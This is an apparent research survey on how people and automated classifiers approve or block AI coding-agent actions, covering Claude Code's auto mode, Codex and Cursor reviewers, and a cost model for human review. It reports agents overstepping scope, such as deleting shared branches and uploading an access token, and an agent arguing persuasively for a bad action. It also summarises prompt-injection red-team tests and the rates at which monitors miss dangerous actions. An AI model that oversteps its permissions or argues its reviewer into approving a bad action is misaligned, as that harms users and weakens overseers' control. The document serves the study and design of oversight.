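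If better training halves the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts and the filter stays the same, the proportion of dangerous requests among those a person reviews also roughly halves. The person may then become more inclined to approve the dangerous requests that remain, so total harm could still fall, but by less than half.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Seven of these, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

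One group approved every action. For a second group, an automated reviewer let 8 harmless actions through and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 in which the agent overstepped. A third group first set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

| Who decides what to ask about | Requests per person | Share of requests that overstepped | Overstepping requests approved |
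|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the person approves everything | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| An automated reviewer | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

Removing eight harmless requests did not make people stricter about the rest. With the automated reviewer, they spent an average of 12 seconds per request instead of 8, but approved slightly more of the actions that overstepped. The average may have risen only because the quick, easy requests were gone. People may have assumed an action was acceptable because it came up during a screened process, though the experiment did not test this.

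The group with its own rules approved even more. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overstepping requests they saw. The strongest objectors may be missing from that figure because they could choose "never" instead. But even counting the actions blocked by "never" rules, 60 per cent of the overstepping actions went ahead. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so its results are less comparable.

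Yan's results do not settle the question about rarity, because overstepping actions were common in every group. Someone who sees four in ten requests overstep is in a different situation from a developer who sees one dangerous command a month. The stakes were also modest, and not every approval was a mistake. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. The experiment does show that cutting the number of requests, even by removing only harmless ones, doesn't by itself make people refuse more.

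### Changing how the request looks or works

Several remedies aim to make people look at a request again. One is the polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. In a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, people heeded these warnings substantially more often than standard ones, and the rate was still high at the end. Polymorphic warnings kept a similar advantage throughout the five-day brain-imaging study. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that security warnings do better when they look different from everyday notifications or require a different kind of response.

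These were ordinary security warnings, and it is uncertain how well the advantage would last over hundreds of agent requests a week. Harnesses could apply the idea with little effort by making dangerous requests look different from routine ones. However, the harness would have to classify requests correctly, and people might pay even less attention to a dangerous command that it wrongly presented as routine.

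Forced delays are less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including a compulsory wait before answering, images shown in two halves, and live feedback on which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that a delay can prevent slips of the hand in easy tasks, but that longer search times did not reduce misses in difficult ones.

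Making an alert hard to override has a larger effect but also its own dangers. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert, which was nearly unavoidable, warned against prescribing a certain antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Clinicians who received it dropped the order in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

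Researchers working on agents have mostly tried to improve the information people see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they used the standard display of the agent's steps. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

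### Raising the stakes or adding a second person

Rewards can make people better at finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still affected performance more. This is another reason to expect Anthropic's testers, who had no stake in the project, to do worse than people responsible for a project. But worrying about risk is not enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 68 per cent of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, but the survey detected no association between greater concern and the use of safeguards.

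Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a second reviewer as a safeguard. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and a third decides when they disagree. Evidence is mixed on whether a second reviewer overcomes the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher helped and another in which adding one did not help. Chen and Howe explain that in the second experiment, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

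A second reviewer would not have stopped most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, even if the two reviewers' decisions were completely independent. If each stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, together they stop about 25 per cent (1 − 0.864²), and three-quarters still go through. A second reviewer helps more when the first already does fairly well, and when the two have different information or habits.

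### Planting test requests

Airports address the rarity of threats with the Threat Image Projection system, which adds pictures of fictitious guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who find one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether such test items also help people find real targets.

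In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the real images contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 images that always contained one, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

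The test images helped only when their targets resembled the ones people were searching for. When all the test images contained one of the two targets, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the tests, which may explain why. A final experiment suggested that the extra targets help by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback.

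Chen and Howe compared planted items with double reading at the same total workload, using volunteers and artificial images. Each image had one reader instead of two, and readers spent the time saved on planted images, which brought the share of images with a target to 44 per cent. In the first experiment, readers took an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image had no target, up from 13.5. In the second, which used images more like tumours, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing gain in sensitivity and did not recommend a clinical trial.

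Accepting more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests may make more sense for agents than for breast screening. A false alarm in screening worries a healthy patient and leads to further tests, while refusing a harmless command usually just means a retry. A remedy that only makes people more willing to refuse could therefore be worthwhile, as long as it doesn't annoy them into switching the prompts off.

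Planted requests would also be easy to build. Anthropic's experiment used one to measure the testers' attention, and a company could regularly test its own developers the same way, since the harness can change the text of a prompt without letting anything run. The tests would show whether attention was slipping and might improve it. The planted requests would have to resemble the dangers that developers really face. Practice at spotting a command that wipes a disk might do little to help them notice the kinds of incidents in Anthropic's own log. In one, an agent deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

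## How software decides when to call a person

Software has to decide which of an agent's many actions to ask a person about. It can follow a fixed rule, such as "always ask before pushing code". It can also use an automated reviewer that judges each action and involves a person only if it keeps refusing. Or the agent itself can ask when it notices that it doesn't know something. Coding agents such as Claude Code combine all three.

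### What a fixed rule can express

Claude Code users can write rules that allow matching actions, block them or prompt the user for approval. A blocking rule applies in every mode, and an "ask" rule still prompts the user in auto mode. A team can therefore use an "ask" rule to make sure a person sees every push to its shared code, whatever the automated reviewer would have decided. Anthropic recommends blocking rules to users who want a hard guarantee, because auto mode can lose a limit stated only in conversation, such as "don't push".

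Few of the limits that developers care about fit this format. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates how many of the security rules that developers write in plain language for Claude Code could be enforced by a built-in control. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6 per cent, but two people who labelled a sample by hand confirmed only about a third of the classifier's matches, so the true share is probably nearer 6 per cent.

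The classifier tended to base its decision on a command or file that a rule could block, without accounting for the rest of the condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" is about what a file contains, but a permission rule checks only the command or the file's location. To enforce limits like that, the harness needs something that can interpret them.

### One command's route through auto mode

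Suppose a developer in auto mode asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored only on the developer's computer and others on a server the whole team uses. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

The harness first checks the command against the user's rules. If none applies, it checks whether the action is read-only or edits a file inside the project. Listing the branches is read-only, so it needs no review. An edit to the source code would also go ahead, because the developer can see it and undo it with version control. Edits to a few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, are an exception.

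Deleting the branches passes neither test, so the command goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second stage is slower and uses more compute, so it is reserved for the few actions that the filter flags.

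In the second stage, the classifier checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The block list covers actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

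The refusal goes back to the agent, in most sessions with the rule that the action matched. The agent is told to look for a safer route rather than work around the block. For example, the agent might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the developer meant. The harness asks the developer to review an action only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If the developer approves that action, auto mode turns back on.

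If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the harness blocks the action. Unattended runs are harder to handle because there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached the limit on refusals. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude now continues with the rest of the job.

### Why the reviewer does not see the agent's explanations

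The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes everything the agent wrote about its own actions. Anthropic did this because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. Without that argument, the classifier has to judge whether the user's request justifies the action.

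The harness also removes what the tools returned, such as the text of files and web pages. That text may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker planted for the agent to follow. A separate program scans the text for such instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

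Withholding tool results makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. For example, the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether the destination is public before a push.

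Other designs let the reviewer investigate. In Cursor's code editor, the reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the built-in agent may run it, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Reading the script would help with the request to run setup.py.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper. It runs each command in a sealed container, records which files the command changed and what it tried to contact, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

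The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1 per cent of these. The comparison included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

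Caper can test a command in advance only if it can undo the effects, so it blocks network connections and records the attempts. For an email or a payment, the reviewer still has to predict the consequences.

### What the March figures measured

Anthropic published its own tests of auto mode in March 2026. It measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. It also generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it should not go.

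| | False alarms on real tool calls | Misses on real overreaching actions | Misses on generated data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The agent can usually just retry after a false alarm, but each one counts towards the limit of twenty refusals, after which the prompts return. An agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless tool calls at the 8.5 per cent false alarm rate without the second stage, and after about 5,000 at the 0.4 per cent rate with it.

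The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it is based on only 52 cases. The classifier missed about 9 of them, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The test also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases through employees who had refused an action or later checks that had flagged one. Unnoticed overreach might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

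Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but accepts that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### When the user's words do not cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier pull request but hasn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The classifier sometimes treated such a request, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

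According to Anthropic, the current rules require a user to name the branch before Claude can force-push, so telling it "you can force-push" does not lift the block. Permission normally covers one action, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user has said the permission is standing.

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first such test of auto mode and used tasks with deliberately vague requests. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese Qwen team, on 128 of these tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose files. The answer key allows the agent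 to delete only the user's own.

Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 per cent of the actions outside the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80 per cent and Codex's approved 93 per cent. The reviewers also blocked many permitted actions. Codex's reviewer blocked 7 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and 10 per cent of the permitted ones, so its decisions did not help distinguish the two. The difference between the two blocking rates was not statistically significant for any of the three reviewers.

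These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the tasks deliberately leave out the limits. It is also debatable whether the reviewers made mistakes. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding them wasn't in the request or in anything the tools had returned, so a stranger asked to approve the deletion would also have had to guess.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, for example, that the agent may delete only a particular user's development files for a particular part of the project. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again.

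| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat of the first test, which also showed that a reviewer's answers can vary. On three occasions, Claude Code's reviewer let through 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions.

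Once the reviewers had the limits, more information about the targets also helped. In a separate comparison across nine models, the added statement cut the miss rate from 58 to 9 per cent, and letting the models read tool results as well cut it to 2 per cent. Tool results helped most when agents cancelled jobs by number, reducing misses from 60 to 4 per cent. Anthropic's view that its classifier rarely needs tool results may therefore hold for obviously dangerous actions but not for questions of ownership.

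Using a stronger model helped less than adding the statement. With a stronger model from the same company, the reviewers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code's reviewer missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and the harness treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms from Claude Code's reviewer rose from 23 to 134. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended.

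Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the three agents ran the 128 tasks again with the limits included, none proposed a forbidden action. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 24 of Qwen Code's and 54 of Codex's ended with a forbidden change. However, the stated limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and real users can't always foresee which limits will matter.

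### The August tests and the change of default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in March and opened it to all users in July. On 7 August, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. At the end of September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual mode as the default for Enterprise plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans. By late November, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, although users and organisations could choose another mode.

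The August post gave the evidence for the change. In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic itself reported the classifier's result. Such obvious dangers should also be easier for a classifier to identify than the vague requests in Yang and colleagues' test.

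Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 per cent of the flagged sessions in auto mode and in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional and users were not randomly assigned to it, so those who chose it may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they did. For example, Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes infrastructure. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

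The flagging could distort the result as well. Suppose 12 sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer unattended runs look more suspicious, the rate would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged or how many there were in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

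Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the rate for ordinary work could be quite different.

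Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. The reviewer in Codex made a bigger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

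The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

### How Codex and Cursor use a reviewer

Codex's reviewer handles only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration using 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. According to OpenAI, the reviewer reduces stops by a factor of roughly 200 overall.

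Cursor's reviewer handles actions that Cursor's lists of trusted commands and sandbox don't cover. According to Gomes and McPeak, it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40 per cent of actions blocked. The reviewer is now the default for new users.

| Product | What goes to the reviewer | Share of reviewed actions blocked | Misses in the company's own tests |
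|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most shell commands, network access and changes outside the project | Not published | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions |
| Codex | Requests to leave the sandbox | About 1% | About 10% of artificial overreaching actions |
| Cursor | Actions not covered by trusted commands or the sandbox | About 4% | Not published |

The blocking rates don't show which reviewer is strictest, because each company sends its reviewer a different selection of actions. If a sandbox handles most of the routine work, the remaining actions are riskier, so a careful reviewer will block a larger share of them. Cursor's 4 per cent also includes both correct refusals and false alarms.

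A low rate of interruptions does not mean that a reviewer is safe, since one that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor built its tests from 6,122 labelled examples, drawn from about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, and added artificial cases of serious harm. It ran cases repeatedly to find those where the reviewer's decisions varied, but it has not published how many dangerous actions the reviewer missed.

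OpenAI reported that its reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in three categories of attack. Across all categories, it caught 90.2 per cent of injections, and Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to attacks that were not very serious.

### When agents ask questions themselves

A reviewer intervenes only after the agent has chosen an action, but the agent can involve a person earlier, while it is still deciding what to do. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

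Claude classified the reasons why it had stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent)
- to get approval before acting (11 per cent)

Better tools might remove some of these stops. An agent that can run the tests doesn't need to ask for the results, and one with the right access doesn't need to ask for a password. Stops to choose between approaches are harder to remove when the choice depends on what the user wants.

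Claude asks more often on difficult tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure but doesn't show that it asks about the right things. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that Claude may fail to stop when it should. Features such as plan mode may also affect the numbers.

To measure whether an agent asks the right questions, researchers need tasks where they know what it ought to ask. The benchmark *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming problems and makes them ambiguous, for example by leaving out a constraint or replacing exact terms with vague ones. It scores whether an agent recovers the missing requirement and how efficiently it asks, so an agent can't do well just by asking about everything.

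Some missing details hardly matter, because any sensible guess will work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect whether an agent completes a software task, and which questions a user can answer. It then uses the results to train agents to ask better questions.

A wrong guess can also do more damage on a larger job. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has agents build whole projects from incomplete descriptions, where one missing requirement can affect the whole program's structure. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent can question a simulated client before it starts, but must then build the software without further help. The benchmark scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the finished program, so researchers can distinguish an agent that never asked from one that got the answer and failed to use it.

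While these benchmarks mainly concern what the user wants built, Yang and colleagues' tasks concern what the agent may touch. In those tasks, the agents often went ahead on a guess. They almost never proposed a forbidden action when the request named the exact target, but they did so in 34 to 63 per cent of requests that gave only a range of tickets. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents ask when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how many questions users would then receive.

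Auto mode may make this harder, since it discourages clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. If Claude doesn't ask which branches the developer meant, the classifier has to decide whether "clean up old branches" covers the ones on the server. Anthropic says this is the kind of judgment the classifier most often gets wrong. The February figures on questions also predate auto mode, so Claude may now ask less often.

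### Whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

An automated reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The two usually come from the same company, and in Yang and colleagues' test Qwen Code used the same model for both. If the agent interprets a vague request as covering a colleague's files, a reviewer with similar training may well interpret it the same way.

The companies reply that the reviewer has a different job from the agent. According to Trębacz and colleagues, an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Claude Code's classifier also can't simply accept the agent's reasoning, because it never reads that reasoning. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment don't test this reply, because the researchers wrote them and no agent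 chose them.

Yang and colleagues' results support part of the reply. When the limits were stated, the same reviewers caught most of the actions they had approved before. Missing information therefore explains much of the apparent blind spot, and a model from another company would have lacked it too. Miss rates ranged from 29 to 87 per cent across the nine models that judged the original requests. The setting that best distinguished permitted from forbidden actions still blocked 30 per cent of the permitted ones.

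Human reviewers may miss the same commands that a classifier misses. Of the 116 planted commands that auto mode let through in Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped six. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. But the testers were working on someone else's project. A developer who asks an agent to delete old branches knows which ones they meant, and neither the agent nor the classifier can look that up.

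The harness could send doubtful cases to that developer, but only if the reviewer identifies them. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user's request authorises each action. On the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 forbidden actions as authorised. When the request stated the limits, it gave 76 of the 84 a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of those, mostly because it rated their likely damage as low.

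## How to place a limited number of human decisions

A developer who can check only a few of an agent's actions has to choose which ones. Nobody needs to approve the agent reading a project file, and most people would want to review a command that deletes a customer database before it runs. Comparing the harder cases in between requires some estimate of what a request for approval is worth. The model below is a simplified way to make that estimate and does not come from any of the studies cited.

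### What one request is worth

Suppose the harness asks a person about action *i*. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the action is dangerous, *h* the chance that the person stops it if it is, and *L*<sub>i</sub> the loss that nobody could undo if it went ahead. The request costs *a* in attention. The person may also refuse a harmless action, which happens at a false alarm rate *f* and costs *w* in lost work. The net gain from asking is:

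gain = *p*<sub>i</sub> × *h* × *L*<sub>i</sub> − *a* − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) × *f* × *w*

Ignoring wrong refusals, asking is worthwhile when *p*<sub>i</sub> is greater than *a*/(*h* × *L*<sub>i</sub>). Suppose a request costs $1 of a developer's time and the developer stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. If the possible loss is $10,000, asking is worthwhile when more than about one in 1,360 such actions is dangerous. If the possible loss is $10, nearly three in four would have to be dangerous. *L* includes only losses that nobody can undo, so a backup reduces the need to ask.

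Human reviewers can lower a system's accuracy by wrongly rejecting its decisions. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of when an environmental AI system should pass decisions to a person, reports an accuracy of 92.7 per cent with no human review. Accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent with a simulated reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time, but fell to 91.3 per cent with one who was right 90 per cent of the time, because that reviewer overturned too many correct decisions. Review slightly raised the total cost when missed cases had a low cost, but cut it by 78 per cent when they cost twenty times as much.

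The formula treats *h* as fixed, but people seem to catch less as requests multiply. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An extra request therefore has a cost that doesn't show up when the harness considers it in isolation. If a person already gets *n* requests, and *D* is the total expected loss (the sum of *p* × *L*) from the actions in those requests, adding another one changes the overall gain by:

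*h*(*n*+1) × *p* × *L* − *a* − [*h*(*n*) − *h*(*n*+1)] × *D*

The last term is the protection lost on all the other requests. For example, suppose one request is about a release with a 10 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so *D* is $1,000. Asking about it prevents $170 of expected loss if *h* is 17 per cent, but only $50 if *h* is 5 per cent. If fatigue from fifty earlier routine requests caused that whole drop in *h*, those requests would cost $120 in lost protection, or $2.40 each. They would cost less if fatigue caused only part of it. Asking about a routine action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1,000 loss prevents at most 17 cents of expected loss.

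Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build this decline into software that decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image. As the person is sent more images, their accuracy rises while they warm up and then falls. In one example it starts at 80 per cent, peaks at 95 per cent and falls towards 50 per cent. The software beat methods that assume constant accuracy, whatever share of the images the AI handled. But the people were simulated, and they tired in the way the software was designed to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a developer's attention fades.

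### Ten thousand actions, ten of them dangerous

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The 10 is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable figure. If the harness asks a person about every action, 0.1 per cent of the requests are dangerous. A person who catches 5 per cent of those stops, on average, one dangerous action per 20,000 requests.

If an automated reviewer screens the actions before the person sees them, with the 17 per cent miss rate and 0.4 per cent false alarm rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March, it flags 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The person then gets about 48 requests, of which about 8, or 17 per cent, are dangerous.

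On average, the automated reviewer lets 1.7 dangerous actions through without the person seeing them. If the person still catches only 5 per cent of the dangerous actions that reach them, they stop an average of 0.4, slightly fewer than before. Filtering stops more dangerous actions only if the person's catch rate rises above 0.05/0.83, or about 6 per cent, however many of the 10,000 actions are dangerous.

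People could well pass it. Forty-eight requests is fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst, and research on rare targets suggests that people object more readily when danger is more common. Yan's experiment casts doubt on this, because people in it refused no more often after an automated reviewer had removed the harmless requests. Even at 17 per cent, the person would stop only 1.4 of the 10.

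The time saving is much more certain. At ten seconds each, 10,000 requests take about 28 hours and 48 take eight minutes. A developer could use some of the time saved to read the script behind a command, which nobody would do for 10,000 requests.

| What the harness does | Requests a person sees | Person's catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every action | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 |
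| Asks about flagged actions | 48 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Asks about flagged actions | 48 | 17% | 1.4 |
| Blocks flagged actions and asks about one in ten | 5 | 5% | 7.5 |
| Blocks flagged actions and never asks | 0 | – | 8.3 |

Blocking flagged actions unless a person overrides the block stops far more dangerous actions than improving the person's attention does, provided overrides are rare. If people review a share *v* of the blocks and approve a share 1 − *h* of the dangerous actions they see, the number stopped is 8.3 × [1 − *v* × (1 − *h*)]. With a very inattentive person, this is 7.5 when *v* is one in ten, but it drops back to 0.4 when the same person reviews every block.

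Auto mode works roughly this way, since it seldom asks a person about a refusal. Anthropic has also deliberately made some blocks awkward to override. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Such blocks can do harm, as the antibiotic alert did when it delayed four patients' treatment. In the example with the agent, it would have to work around about 40 blocks on harmless actions. The figure of 8.3 is also optimistic, because an agent looking for another route may choose one that is just as dangerous and that the reviewer misses.

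The uncertainty in Anthropic's 17 per cent matters little here, because the catch rate a person needs only moves between 5.5 and 7.1 per cent across the confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Vague instructions are a bigger problem. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 per cent of the permitted ones. At those rates, it would flag 1.9 dangerous actions and nearly 2,000 harmless ones, so about 0.1 per cent of the requests would be dangerous, the same as with no filter. A developer may therefore gain more by spending a minute stating the limits of a task than by answering requests later.

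Sending people fewer requests can also leave them less prepared for the ones they get. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare and difficult cases while taking away the routine practice they need to handle them. A developer who sees only 48 flagged actions out of 10,000 may no longer know what the agent normally does.

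### Choosing what to review on a fixed budget

A team with time for a set number of reviews can use the model to rank the candidates by *p* × *h* × *L* divided by the cost of the review, instead of by risk. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar rule in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using AI-written answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They multiplied the risk that an answer was wrong by how readily a reviewer could correct it and by its impact, then divided by the cost of checking.

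Half of the 720 answers were wrong, and the budget covered 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula selected almost the same number of wrong answers for review. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of those selected by the full formula, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone. After corrections, 71.6 per cent of the wrong answers remained with the full formula and 88.1 per cent with risk alone.

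The full formula also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were harder to correct. For dangerous actions, that would be both harmful and unnecessary, since a person who can't work out how to fix a risky command can still refuse it. No people took part in the test, and Park and colleagues scored each type of error for impact and ease of correction themselves.

The budget also depends on how well software can tell which cases need a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 agent systems. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, gave each agent 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a clinician, and the rest stood.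 If *c* is the share of answers that stand, *A* their accuracy and *A*<sub>h</sub> the clinician's success rate on the others, then:

reliability = *c* × *A* + (1 − *c*) × *A*<sub>h</sub>

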